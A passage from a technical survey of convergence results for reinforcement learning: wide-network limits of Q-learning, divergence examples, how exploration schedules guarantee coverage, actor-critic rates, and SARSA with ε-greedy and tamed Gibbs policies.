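Sirignano and Spiliopoulos hoped to extend their result to every γ below 1 and left this open. A small example shows that the extension fails in general. Take one state and two actions, and let all rewards be zero, so that Q* is zero. Encode the state as 1 and the actions as 5 and 2, which gives the input vectors (1,5) and (1,2). Use tanh units with small initial inner weights. Since tanh is almost linear near zero, A is then close to a multiple of the matrix of dot products

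| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 26 | 11 |
| Second action | 11 | 5 |

This matrix is positive definite, since its determinant is 130 − 121 = 9. The learner takes each action half the time, and γ = 0.9.

Suppose that the estimates are 2c and c for some positive c. The target for both actions is 0.9 × 2c = 1.8c, so the Bellman errors are −0.2c and 0.8c. Multiplying by the frequencies gives −0.1c and 0.4c, and multiplying by the matrix gives the rates of change:

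26 × (−0.1c) + 11 × 0.4c = 1.8c,
11 × (−0.1c) + 5 × 0.4c = 0.9c.

Each estimate grows at a rate of 0.9 times its current size, so both grow exponentially and their ratio stays the same. The second action's estimate is below its target, and each correction to it raises the first action's estimate by more than twice as much, which raises the target again.

The network's exact kernel differs slightly from the matrix of dot products, but the system still has a growing solution close to this one when the matrix changes slightly. A range of starting ratios leads to the same growth, and the random initial outputs fall in that range with positive probability. So the estimates can diverge even though A is positive definite, the learner tries both actions equally often, and Q* is the only rest point.

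Bootstrapping causes the trouble. If the targets y are fixed, the ODE becomes dh/dt = A D(y − h), and h converges to y whenever A is positive definite and positivity holds. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos prove this for ordinary regression and use the same idea for decision problems that end after a fixed number of steps J. Their network has separate outer weights for each time step, and the estimates at step j bootstrap only from those at step j+1. The final reward is known, so the last decision has fixed targets and its estimates converge first. The estimates for earlier steps then converge in turn, for every γ up to and including 1.

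The finite-horizon theorem needs a stronger form of positivity, in which every state-action pair has positive probability at every time step. This fails at step 0 if all episodes start in the same state, so the initial state must be drawn from a distribution that gives every state positive probability.

A target network helps here, as it does with linear features that can represent every table. If the learner trains until the estimates match the targets before each refresh of the target network, positivity is enough for convergence at any γ below 1 in the infinite-width limit.

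### Pairs that never appear

The ODE still holds when some frequencies are zero, so it also describes what a wide network learns about pairs that are missing from the data. Let S be the set of visited pairs and U the set of unvisited ones. Split A into blocks, so that A_SS contains the influence of visited pairs on each other and A_US their influence on unvisited pairs. Only visited pairs drive the updates. If w denotes the vector of their Bellman errors, each multiplied by its frequency, then

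dh_S/dt = A_SS w and dh_U/dt = A_US w.

The block A_SS is positive definite because A is. We can therefore solve the first equation for w and substitute the result into the second:

dh_U/dt = A_US A_SS⁻¹ dh_S/dt.

Since A does not change during training, integrating from time 0 gives

h_U(t) = h_U(0) + A_US A_SS⁻¹(h_S(t) − h_S(0)).

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos do not state this formula, but it follows directly from their limit equation. The estimate at an unvisited pair is its random initial value plus a kernel interpolation of what the network has learned at visited pairs. The unvisited pair's own reward and transitions do not appear in the formula. Two networks that learn identical values at the visited pairs can still give different values at unvisited ones because they started from different random weights.

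In a table, A_US is zero and the estimates for unvisited pairs never change. In a network, they change along with the estimates for visited pairs, and can affect those in turn through the maximum in the target. In the earlier one-state problem, L gives a reward of 1, R gives 2 and γ = 0.5, so the true values are 3 for L and 4 for R. Suppose the learner always takes L, the state is encoded as 1, and the network is the same kind as in the last example, with initial estimates close to zero. The formula then reduces to h(R) = κh(L), where κ = A(R,L)/A(L,L) depends only on how the programmer encodes the actions.

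| Code for L | Code for R | κ | Final estimate for L | Final estimate for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Table | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.42 | 2 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.4 | 3.33 | 4.67 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.2 | Diverges | Diverges |

When κ is at most 1, the maximum is the estimate for L, which settles at 2, the correct value of always taking L. When κ is between 1 and 2, the maximum is the estimate for R, so h(L) = 1 + 0.5κh(L), and both estimates settle above those of the table. When κ is above 2, this equation has no positive solution, and both estimates grow without limit. All four learners receive the same data, which contains no evidence about R.

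The last row would be harmless if the learner tried both actions equally often. With two actions, the theorem guarantees convergence for γ below 2/3, so the same network would converge to the true values, 3 and 4.

Achiam and colleagues describe the same loop in practical deep Q-learning. If the network generalises little, the values of missing pairs stay near where they were initialised, so the estimates are inaccurate but do not necessarily diverge. If it generalises strongly, an upward drift at missing pairs can raise the targets of visited ones, which reinforces the drift. They suggest that large-scale data collection and better exploration stabilise deep Q-learning mainly by reducing the number of missing pairs.

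They also propose an algorithm, PreQN, that multiplies the temporal differences in each batch of data by the inverse of the batch's kernel matrix. This cancels the influence of pairs in the batch on each other. PreQN trained stably on standard simulated control tasks without a target network, but it cannot replace missing data. If we apply the same correction to all the visited pairs in the wide limit, w becomes A_SS⁻¹w in both equations and the formula for unvisited pairs does not change, so the estimates in the last row of the table would still diverge.

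### What the limit leaves out

In the infinite-width limit, a network's internal features stay as they were at random initialisation, and learning only recombines them. Practical networks also change their features during training. Achiam and colleagues show that a small average update changes the estimates of any differentiable network by approximately αKD(TQ − Q), where K contains the inner products of the network's current gradients. This has the same form as the limit equation, but K changes with the weights, and nothing guarantees that it stays invertible.

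The theorem lets N go to infinity over a fixed time interval, and the analysis lets time go to infinity only afterwards, so it does not show that a network of any particular size converges if it trains for long enough. Lam and colleagues explain that this method of proof gives no estimate of the gap between a finite network and its limit, which is why they exclude large but finite networks from their own results. The theorem also requires a smooth, bounded σ, which rules out the popular ReLU function. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos leave networks with several layers to future work.

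Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Deep Q-Learning*, analyse finite networks with several layers and continuous states. They do not assume positivity, they let the behaviour policy depend on the current weights, and they allow the states to have several stationary distributions. In return, they assume that the weights and states remain bounded, which excludes divergence from the outset. They conclude that the weights approach values at which the average update is zero:

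E_μ̄[((TQ_θ)(x,a) − Q_θ(x,a)) ∇Q_θ(x,a)] = 0,

where μ̄ is a limiting distribution of the training data. Boundedness alone does not force the weights to settle, since a solution of an ODE can circle for ever, so the equation is best read as a description of where they can settle.

The equation is also weaker than TQ = Q, because positive and negative Bellman errors can cancel in the average unless the gradients at the visited pairs are linearly independent. In the infinite-width limit, these gradients are independent because the kernel is positive definite. Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier describe the limit of Q-learning as a local minimum of the average squared Bellman error, but the equation does not imply this, because the Q-learning update ignores the effect of θ on the target.

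Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier use the result to explain why a trained network may perform well in some situations and poorly in others. Suppose action a is optimal in a group of states with positive probability under μ̄, but the pairs of those states with a have probability zero. The equation then does not constrain the estimates at those pairs, so we cannot expect the trained agent to choose a. They suggest estimating μ̄ from the simulator to find such gaps. They also extend the analysis to experience replay, in which the learner stores past transitions and trains on random samples of them. Replay changes μ̄ and therefore which errors count most, but it can only repeat transitions the learner has already seen.

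Other convergence results replace infinite width with different assumptions. Xu and Gu proved in 2020 that the error of neural Q-learning falls in proportion to 1/√T over T steps if the network is wide enough. According to *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026), their proof does not require independent samples. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 result for deep Q-networks with ε-greedy exploration and replay, in which the worst error falls in proportion to 1/√n for n stored transitions. That result assumes the network can represent the true Q-function exactly. *Universal Approximation Theorem of Deep Q-Networks* (2025) relies on a similar assumption in its ODE argument and notes that a fixed finite network may not satisfy it. *Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces* (2026) studies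 how well networks can approximate repeated Bellman updates, and states that this does not guarantee convergence in training.

More recent work has extended the wide-network limit mainly to actor-critic methods, in which one network chooses actions and a second, the critic, estimates their values. *Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs* (2025) derives such a limit for continuous-time control problems. For finite decision problems, Lam and colleagues obtain the same kernel A as in Q-learning, but their critic converges for every γ below 1.

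The critic, by contrast, evaluates the current policy, so its target uses an average over that policy's actions instead of the maximum. For a fixed policy, the next pair has the same distribution μ as the current one, so E_μ[g²] is at most E_μ[e²] and the proof no longer needs the factor K. Positivity is still necessary, and Lam and colleagues maintain it by reducing random exploration slowly enough for the critic to keep up.

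## How exploration makes the distribution positive, and how fast it may fade

The person running a learning algorithm can give every action positive probability, but cannot directly guarantee that every state-action pair has positive frequency, because how often the learner reaches each state depends heavily on the environment. How much exploration is enough and how quickly it may fade therefore depend on the environment as well as the policy.

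### Communicating processes

A decision process is communicating if, for any two states x and y, some policy can get from x to y. This property depends only on the environment. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) assumes it because effective learning usually requires returning to every state many times.

In a finite communicating process, any fixed policy that gives every action positive probability satisfies positivity. For any states x and y, some policy can get from x to y through finitely many actions and transitions, each with positive probability. The behaviour policy b also takes each of those actions with positive probability, so it can follow the same route and then take any action u in y. The chain of state-action pairs is therefore irreducible, and its stationary distribution is positive at every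 pair.

Both conditions are necessary. If b never takes some action in a state, that state-action pair has frequency zero, and if no policy can get from x to y, a trajectory that starts in x never visits y. The hallway with locking doors fails for the second reason. Some problems also have states that cannot occur. Suppose a learner pulls one of several levers at each step, and the state lists how long ago it pulled each one. It cannot have pulled two levers on the same step, so many combinations are impossible. *State-Separated SARSA* (2024), which studies rewards that recover over time, points out that no policy can reach some of its states. Only the values of reachable states matter for choosing actions, so it is enough to require positivity there.

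Lam and colleagues need a stronger property than communication. They require a number n₀ such that, for every n ≥ n₀, the learner can get from any pair to any state in exactly n steps. They state that every communicating process has this property, but periodic ones do not. For example, if every action switches between two states, the process is communicating, but the learner can return to its starting state only in an even number of steps. The property does hold if the chain under uniformly random actions is irreducible and aperiodic.

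### How much each rule guarantees

Exploration rules differ in the smallest probability they give any action. With K actions, uniform random choice gives each action probability 1/K. An ε-greedy policy gives every action at least ε/K, because its random choices include all K actions. In state x, a softmax policy takes action a with probability proportional to e^(βQ(x,a)), where Q(x,a) is the action's estimated value and a larger β favours the best estimates more strongly. If the estimates in a state differ by at most G, every action has probability at least 1/(1+(K−1)e^(βG)).

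| Rule | Lower bound on b(a\|x) | Value for two actions |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/K | 0.5 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | ε/K | 0.05 |
| Softmax, βG = 3 | 1/(1+(K−1)e^(βG)) | 0.047 |
| Softmax, βG = 10 | 1/(1+(K−1)e^(βG)) | 0.000045 |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 |

The softmax bound depends on the estimates themselves, and if they diverge it can fall to zero. (The tamed Gibbs policies of Mehta and Meyn rescale the estimates to prevent this.) Lam and colleagues avoid the problem by mixing their softmax policy f with uniform random choice:

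g(a|x) = η/K + (1−η)f(a|x).

The exploration rate η plays the role of ε, and every action has probability at least η/K whatever f does.

A greedy policy does not guarantee that every state-action pair is visited, yet Singh and colleagues list several successful programs that learned greedily, including the best backgammon program of its time. In backgammon, the dice lead to a wide range of positions whatever the program plays, which provides some exploration even under a greedy policy.

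### A corridor with a way back

Suppose a corridor has states 0 to 10. "Forward" moves the learner one state along, or leaves it in place at state 10, and "return" takes it back to state 0. Returning gives a small reward and the only large reward is at the far end, so "return" is the greedy action in every state for a learner that has not yet found the far end.

Let p be the probability of going forward. To be in state 5, the learner must have gone forward on its last five steps and returned on the one before, so

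μ(5) = p⁵(1−p).

With ε = 0.1, p is 0.05 and μ(5) is 0.05⁵ × 0.95, or about 3 in 10 million. Under uniform random actions, μ(5) is 1/64, or about 1.6%.

| ε | Probability of "forward" | Frequency of state 5 | Average steps between visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 0.5 | 0.016 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 million |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹² | 320 billion |

Each tenfold cut in ε divides the bound on the action probabilities by 10. Cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.01 divides the frequency of state 5 by almost 100,000, because the learner has to make five unlikely choices in a row to reach it.

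How often a state is visited depends on the greedy policy as well as on ε. If "forward" were greedy everywhere, state 5 would have frequency 0.95⁵ × 0.05, or about 4 in 100, even though ε would still be 0.1 and every action would still have probability at least 0.05.

Uniform actions also do not give the most even coverage of pairs. The rarest pairs under uniform actions are the four in states 9 and 10, each with frequency 1/2048. A policy that goes forward 90 per cent of the time raises the smallest frequency to about 1/258, but choosing this policy requires knowing which action leads down the corridor.

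Wang and Sirignano (2021), in *Global Convergence of the ODE Limit for Online Actor-Critic Algorithms*, prove a lower bound that covers all such cases. From any starting pair, the probability of being at (y,u) after n₀ steps is a sum over routes. Each route contributes a product of transition probabilities and n₀ action probabilities. Every action probability is at least η/K, so the sum is at least Cη^n₀, where C is a positive constant that depends on the environment and on K. Running the chain for n₀ steps leaves its stationary distribution unchanged, so

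μ(y,u) ≥ Cη^n₀ for every pair.

The exponent n₀ is the number of steps after which the learner could be in any state, whichever pair it started from. In the corridor n₀ is 11, since a learner that has just chosen "return" needs one step to get back to state 0 and ten more to reach state 10. The rarest pair there, "forward" in state 10, has frequency (ε/2)¹¹, which equals the bound. If the next state were drawn at random regardless of the action, n₀ would be 1, and halving η would at worst halve the smallest frequency.

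### Greedy in the limit with infinite exploration

A learner that keeps exploring at a fixed rate never settles on its best policy. Singh and colleagues therefore studied policies that are greedy in the limit with infinite exploration (GLIE). Such a policy tries each action infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often, and its probability of acting greedily tends to one.

In a finite communicating process, the learner then visits every pair infinitely often. Suppose it visited only some of the states infinitely often. Because the process is communicating, some action in one of those states leads outside them with positive probability. The learner takes that action infinitely often, so it reaches a state outside them infinitely often, which contradicts the supposition.

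Under a GLIE policy, tabular Q-learning with suitable step sizes converges to Q*, and the learner's behaviour converges to an optimal policy. SARSA needs the policy to become greedy in the limit even to learn Q*, because its target uses the action the learner takes next. The average difference between this target and Q-learning's goes to zero as exploration fades.

The positivity assumption fails in this limit because the share of non-greedy actions tends to zero. The tabular result therefore depends on each pair having its own step sizes.

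Whether exploration is infinite depends on how fast ε falls. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives ε-greedy with ε "vanishing to 0 gradually" as an example of a GLIE policy, but in the corridor ε = 1/t vanishes too quickly. At time t the learner goes forward with probability 1/(2t). These probabilities sum to infinity, so it visits state 1 infinitely often. To get past state 1, it must go forward twice in a row. It does this at times t−1 and t with probability 1/(4t(t−1)), and these probabilities sum to 1/4. At least three quarters of learners that start in state 0 therefore never get past state 1.

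Singh and colleagues instead set ε = c/n(x), where n(x) counts the visits to the current state and c is between 0 and 1. At the i-th visit to a state, each action has probability at least c/(Ki). The sum of these lower bounds over i is infinite, so the learner tries every action infinitely often, by a version of the Borel–Cantelli lemma that allows for dependence on the past. ε stays high in rarely visited states, even late in training.

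The guarantee implies little about any practical length of time. If c is close to 1 and "return" is still the greedy action, a million steps in the corridor include, on average, about seven visits to state 1 and about one to state 2. After a trillion steps, the averages are about 14 visits to state 1 and still fewer than two to state 2.

A schedule that depends only on time can also work if it decays slowly enough. With ε = t^(−ω), the learner takes the rarest pair infinitely often only if 11ω ≤ 1, because reaching and taking it requires 11 forward moves in a row. At ω = 1/11, the learner still chooses at random 28 per cent of the time after a million steps.

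For softmax, β must grow without limit, but no faster than log n(x) divided by the gap between the highest and lowest action-value estimates in state x, where n(x) is the number of visits to x. The least likely action then has probability at least 1/(Kn(x)), and the same argument applies. *On the convergence of projective-simulation-based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes* (2019) adapts this rule to episodic tasks by using one β for all states and changing it only between episodes.

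A fixed period of random exploration followed by greedy choices is not enough, because some pairs may then stop being updated. *State-Separated SARSA* acknowledges this problem with its own explore-first rule. In large or continuous problems, even ε-greedy fails to visit every pair infinitely often, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), although practitioners still use it because it requires little computation.

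### Fading exploration in actor-critic methods

Lam and colleagues study fading exploration without separate step sizes for each pair. Their wide-network critic learns from data from the policy g above, whose exploration rate η_t falls to zero. As in the Q-learning limit, t is the number of updates divided by the number of hidden units.

The critic's estimates move towards the value of the current policy g. The rarest pair has frequency at least Cη_t^n₀, so the updates shrink the critic's error at a rate at least proportional to (1−γ)η_t^n₀. The actor's updates move the critic's target at a speed of at most order ζ_t, the actor's learning rate. The error settles where these two effects balance, at about ζ_t/η_t^n₀.

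The actor needs the value of its own policy f, without the added exploration. With rewards between −1 and 1, this differs from the value of g by at most 2γη_t/(1−γ)². Apart from constants, the critic's total error is therefore at most

ζ_t/η_t^n₀ + η_t.

Slower fading reduces the first term and increases the second. Lam and colleagues allow two kinds of schedule:

| Actor's learning rate ζ_t | Exploration rate η_t | Condition | Critic's error |
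|---|---|---|---|
| (1+t)^(−ν) | (1+t)^(−ω) | n₀ω < ν ≤ 1 | Falls like t^(−r), where r is the smaller of ν − n₀ω and ω |
| 1/(1+t) | 1/(1+log²(1+t)) | None on n₀ | Falls like 1/log² t |

For the power schedule with ν = 1, the best choice is ω = 1/(n₀+1), which makes the error fall like t^(−1/(n₀+1)). Halving the error then requires multiplying t by 4 if n₀ is 1, and by 4,096 if n₀ is 11, as in the corridor.

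Choosing ω this way requires knowing n₀. When n₀ is unknown, Lam and colleagues suggest tuning the exponents by experiment. The logarithmic schedule works for every n₀ because t eventually outgrows any power of log t, but this can take a long time. For n₀ = 11 and ignoring constants, ζ_t/η_t^n₀ does not stay below 1 until t is about 10⁴⁴.

The table gives a slower rate for the logarithmic schedule than their theorem, in which the squared error falls almost like 1/t. The theorem's rate cannot hold in general. One counterexample has a single state, two actions with rewards 1 and 0, and an actor that has learned to prefer the first action. Exploration lowers the value of g below that of f by an amount proportional to η_t. The critic learns the value of g, so its error relative to the value of f cannot shrink faster than 1/log² t.

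If exploration fades too fast, the critic may stop learning before its estimates are correct. Suppose that η_t = (1+t)^(−1/2), which the theorem allows when n₀ is 1. In the corridor, with "return" still the preferred action, the pair "forward" in state 5 has frequency at most (η_t/2)⁶. Over all time these frequencies add up to at most

∫ (η_t/2)⁶ dt = (1/64) ∫ (1+t)^(−3) dt = 1/128.

For a tabular critic with γ = 0 and a learning rate of 1, the pair's error shrinks at a rate equal to the pair's frequency. The critic therefore removes less than one per cent of the initial error, however long it trains.

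A moving target makes the requirement stricter. If η_t^n₀ falls as fast as the actor's learning rate, the bound no longer ensures that the critic catches up. Lam and colleagues describe this as taking optimisation steps before the Markov chain has reached its stationary distribution, so that the actor follows an incorrect gradient even late in training. They summarise the requirement as exploration fading more slowly than the actor's learning rate, but for n₀ above 1 their proof also requires the power η_t^n₀ to fade more slowly than that rate. This is a worst-case condition, and the critic can still converge when exploration fades faster if the actor's own policy already visits every pair often.

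In an earlier paper, Wang and Sirignano prove a similar result for tables, using only the logarithmic schedule. They obtain the same 1/log² t rate for the critic, and show that the actor's expected return approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/log t if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. For networks, Lam and colleagues prove that the actor reaches a point where the gradient of its expected return is zero. To conclude that the policy is optimal, they also assume a bound on how much more often an optimal policy visits any state-action pair than the actor does. They acknowledge that this assumption may be impossible to check in practice.

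The tabular paper also shows why exploration must not fade too slowly. Exploration distorts the actor's updates by an amount of order ζ_tη_t, and the proof requires the total distortion to be finite. Substituting u = log(1+t) gives

∫ ζ_tη_t dt = ∫ du/(1+u²) = π/2.

If the exploration rate were 1/(1+log(1+t)), without the square, the integral would be infinite. For the power schedules, the corresponding requirement is ν + ω > 1. In the corridor, ω must be below 1/11, so the actor's exponent ν must be above 10/11. The full theorem on the actor's convergence requires a slightly larger ν, above 12/13.

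### The price of exploring

Exploration reduces reward for as long as it lasts. With one state and two actions that give rewards of 1 and 0, an ε-greedy learner that already prefers the better action loses ε/2 per step on average, or 50,000 over a million steps at ε = 0.1. Over the same million steps, it loses about 7 with the visit-count schedule with c close to 1, and about 3,100 with the logarithmic schedule with one step per unit of time. In the corridor, however, a learner using the visit-count schedule hardly ever gets past state 1.

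Exploration can also change which policy is best. Singh and colleagues give a three-state example in which an exploratory action can be dangerous near the best route. With γ = 0.9 and no exploration, the action leading towards the danger is worth 75.8 and the safer one 74.9. If the learner explores half the time, these values become 58.6 and 58.8, so the safer action is better.

Q-learning still prefers the riskier action, because its target is calculated as if every action from the next step onwards were greedy. Tabular SARSA with a fixed ε accounts for the reward lost through exploration. Singh and colleagues prove that it converges to the best policy that explores in this way, if every action keeps positive probability and each pair's step sizes meet the Robbins–Monro conditions. *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) describes tabular SARSA's behaviour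 as unknown for policies that do not change with time, but Singh and colleagues' theorem covers fixed ε-greedy exploration.

Singh and colleagues call this arrangement somewhat self-contradictory, because a learner whose step sizes tend to zero keeps exploring after it has lost the ability to learn from what it finds. Fading exploration avoids a permanent loss in performance, but makes the learner slower to adapt if the environment changes.

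With function approximation, exploration has another drawback because it moves the data away from the greedy policy that Q-learning evaluates. If the learner acts almost greedily, the next action in the data is nearly always the one in the Q-learning target, so the update is close to the on-policy update, which has a convergence proof for linear features. But to stay close to the greedy policy, the learner must change its behaviour policy as the estimates change, so there is no longer a single fixed μ.

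For a fixed behaviour policy, less exploration can weaken the guarantees. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the convergence proof for wide Q-networks covers only discount factors below about 0.095, and this limit tends to zero as ε does.

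## Behaviour policies that change with the estimates

An ε-greedy or softmax learner chooses its actions from its current estimates, so its behaviour policy b_θ depends on the parameters θ. Each θ has its own stationary distribution μ_θ. If E_θ denotes an average under μ_θ, the mean ODE for linear features becomes

dθ/dt = E_θ[φ(x,a)((TQ_θ)(x,a) − φ(x,a)ᵀθ)].

An update now changes the estimates and also the weight that each pair receives in later updates.

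This can cause trouble even if μ_θ is positive at every pair for every θ. Take the one-state problem in which L pays 1 and R pays 2, but let γ = 0 and give both actions a single shared parameter, with feature 1 for L and −1 for R. The estimates are then θ and −θ, which cannot both be correct. If the learner takes L with probability p_L, the average update is

p_L(1 − θ) − (1 − p_L)(2 + θ) = 3p_L − 2 − θ.

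A learner that acts at random has p_L = 1/2, so θ converges to −0.5 and the greedy action is R, the correct one. An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 has p_L = 0.95 when θ is positive and 0.05 when θ is negative. The mean ODE then converges to 0.85 from any positive start and to −1.85 from any negative one. At 0.85 the learner takes L, the worse action, 95 per cent of the time, even though both actions always have frequency at least 0.05 and there is no bootstrapping. It stays with L because nearly all its data come from L, and a positive θ fits those data well.

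### A lower bound and smoothness for all θ

Convergence proofs for changing policies usually add two conditions. One is a lower bound on exploration that holds for all θ. An ordinary softmax does not meet it, because its smallest action probabilities can tend to zero as the parameters grow. The smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix Σ_θ may then tend to zero too, in which case the proof can no longer show that the updates pull distant parameters back.

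The other condition is that the policy changes smoothly. A policy is Lipschitz in θ with constant C if

‖b_θ − b_θ′‖ ≤ C‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′.

The stationary distribution must also change smoothly, and this depends on the lower bound. In the two-state example, the share of time in A is q/(p+q), where p and q are the probabilities of moving out of A and B. If p = q = 0.5, raising p by 0.01 lowers this share from 0.5 to 0.495. If p = q = 0.01, the same change lowers it from 0.5 to 0.33. In general, the share changes with p at a rate of at most 1/(4p), so when the policy explores little, a small change in action probabilities can cause a large change in μ_θ.

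The distribution of the data also lags behind μ_θ, because the learner reached its current state by following slightly older policies. *Finite-Sample Analysis for SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) controls this lag by comparing the learner with a hypothetical one whose policy has stayed fixed for the last τ steps. The difference between them depends on how much the action probabilities change over those steps, and this change is small if the step sizes are small and the policy is smooth.

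### The SARSA theorem

For any frozen θ, SARSA is an on-policy method. The corrected paper by Melo and colleagues proves that it converges under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states, and b_θ(a|x) ≥ ε/K for each of the K actions, in every state and for every θ.
- The policy is Lipschitz in θ with constant C.
- For each θ, the chain is uniformly ergodic and the features are linearly independent under μ_θ.
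- The step sizes satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions.

There is then some C₀ > 0 such that SARSA converges with probability one whenever C < C₀.

The proof writes the mean ODE as dθ/dt = A_θθ + c_θ, where A_θ and c_θ are the matrix and vector from the on-policy case, averaged under μ_θ. For a frozen policy, the earlier argument gives vᵀA_θv ≤ −(1−γ)vᵀΣ_θv. The policies that satisfy the lower bound form a closed and bounded set, on which the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is continuous and positive. It therefore has a positive minimum λ, and

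vᵀA_θv ≤ −m‖v‖², with m = (1−γ)λ,

for all θ. The constant m depends on ε but not on C.

The next step is to show that a rest point exists. If the policy were frozen at b_θ, the parameters would converge to −A_θ⁻¹c_θ. This limit is continuous in θ and lies in the same ball around zero for every θ. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself has a fixed point, so some θ* equals the limit under its own policy, b_θ*.

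Now let v = θ − θ*. Because the policy is smooth, A_θ and c_θ differ from their values at θ* by at most a multiple of C‖v‖. Combining this with the previous bound gives

d‖v‖²/dt ≤ −2(m − L)‖v‖²,

where L is proportional to C. The parameters approach θ* if the pull m is stronger than the effect L of the changing policy. *Convergence of SARSA with linear function approximation* (2023) proves a parallel theorem for problems with a random horizon.

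In the example where L gives a reward of 1 and R a reward of 2, the average update 3p_L − 2 − θ decreases with θ everywhere if p_L rises by less than 1/3 per unit of θ. If the learner mixes 10 per cent random actions with a softmax of strength β, this condition holds for β below about 0.74. At β = 0.5, the only rest point is θ ≈ −1.25, where the learner takes R, the better action, 75 per cent of the time. At β = 5, there are again two stable limits, near 0.85 and −1.85.

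The theorem therefore limits how sharply the policy may change with the estimates. Yet SARSA can approximate Q* only if exploration fades, which for this kind of policy means reducing both ε and the softmax temperature 1/β. Melo and colleagues give two reasons why their proof then fails. The policy approaches the greedy policy, which jumps when a different action becomes the best, so C is unlikely to stay below C₀. The lower bound ε/K also goes to zero, so the proof no longer guarantees a positive m. *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* gives the Lipschitz constant of such a mixed policy with respect to the estimates as (1−ε)β, which goes to infinity as the softmax approaches ε-greedy choice. The paper shows that a version of SARSA with projected parameters still converges to a bounded region for any Lipschitz constant, though not necessarily to a point.

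### Chattering under ε-greedy choice

If the rewards in the example are instead −1 for L and −2 for R, the average update is 2 − 3p_L − θ. With ε = 0.1, this is −0.85 − θ when θ is positive and 1.85 − θ when θ is negative, so θ moves towards zero from both sides. Each time θ crosses zero, the greedy action changes and the average update reverses direction. θ converges to zero, but the greedy action keeps switching, which is called chattering.

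The two directions cancel when the learner spends about 69 per cent of its time with L as the greedy action. Including exploration, it then takes L two-thirds of the time and R one-third, although L is always better. A softmax with β = 5 and the same ε removes the switching, but the learner still mixes the two actions. θ settles at about 0.07, and the learner takes L about 64 per cent of the time. In this example the average update decreases with θ for every β, so θ converges however large the Lipschitz constant is. Convergence therefore does not require C < C₀, although that condition is sufficient.

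Geoffrey Gordon described chattering in SARSA in 1996. Melo and colleagues note that his example does not contradict their theorem, because an ε-greedy policy is not Lipschitz. Gordon's later paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, proves that the parameters cannot diverge if SARSA changes its ε-greedy policy only between episodes. While the policy stays the same, the average update moves the parameters towards that policy's fixed point. There are only finitely many greedy policies, so these fixed points lie in a bounded region. Far enough outside that region, the average update moves the parameters inwards under every policy. Gordon warns that the resulting bound is too loose to show that the estimates are useful.

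In *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) analyse linear Q-learning and linear SARSA by dividing the parameter space into greedy regions, within which the greedy policy stays the same. Within each region, the average update is a linear function of θ. Its zero, which they call a landmark, may lie inside or outside the region. The average update jumps at the boundaries between regions, and the usual ODE may have no solution there.

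They replace the ODE with a differential inclusion,

dθ/dt ∈ h(θ),

where h(θ) is a set of permitted directions. Inside a region, the set contains only the average update. On a boundary, it contains every weighted average of the updates from the adjoining regions. In the chattering example, h(0) is the interval from −0.85 to 1.85. It contains zero, so the parameter can rest there. With more parameters, a path may slide along a boundary until the two sides cancel, which Gopalan and Thoppe call a sliding mode.

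They prove that parameters that stay bounded approach a set that solutions of the inclusion never have to leave. The theorem assumes that every ε-greedy policy gives an ergodic chain, that the features are linearly independent, and that the learner draws each state from the stationary distribution of its current policy. These conditions ensure boundedness for SARSA, but Q-learning needs a further assumption.

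Gopalan and Thoppe apply this to a problem with two states, two actions and two parameters, in which the features can represent Q* exactly. They ran a linear version of DeepMind's Atari algorithm three times from the same parameters, where the greedy policy was optimal. One run converged to the optimal policy, one converged to a worse policy, and one kept switching between two worse policies. The inclusion's three stable limits, two landmarks and a point on a boundary, match these outcomes. In another example, the parameters always converge, but to the worst of the four deterministic policies.

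They also prove that tabular Q-learning with ε-greedy choice still converges to Q*. The distribution μ_θ also changes discontinuously with θ here, but there are only finitely many ε-greedy policies, so the smallest frequency that any state-action pair has under any of them is positive. The largest error in the estimates therefore keeps shrinking whichever of these policies the learner is using. This uniform lower bound is enough in the tabular case, so the policy need not vary smoothly with the estimates.

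### The tamed Gibbs policy

With linear features, an ordinary softmax is smooth in θ, but the average update it produces may not be globally Lipschitz. When θ has a large size r, a small change in θ, whose size does not depend on r, can change the greedy action and with it most of the action probabilities. The average update is roughly A_θ θ, so it can then change by an amount of order r, and no single Lipschitz constant works for every r.

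Meyn (2023), in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism*, solves this problem by making the softmax weaker as the parameters grow. For rewards, the tamed Gibbs policy is

b_θ(a|x) = (1−ε) exp(κ_θQ_θ(x,a)) / Σ_u exp(κ_θQ_θ(x,u)) + εν(a),

where ν is a fixed distribution over actions. Mehta and Meyn use

κ_θ = κ/√(1+‖θ‖²),

and put a minus sign in the exponents because they minimise costs. Meyn's original version sets κ_θ = κ/‖θ‖ once ‖θ‖ is at least 1. Doubling large parameters doubles the gaps between the estimates but halves κ_θ, so the action probabilities hardly change. The policy depends mainly on the direction of θ, and a large κ makes it nearly greedy.

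Meyn proves two results about Q-learning with this policy when ε is small enough and κ is large enough. With probability one, the parameters eventually stay within a fixed distance of zero, and that distance is the same for every starting point. The projected Bellman equation also has at least one solution. Mehta and Meyn's one-parameter example showed that neither result is guaranteed with a fixed random policy.

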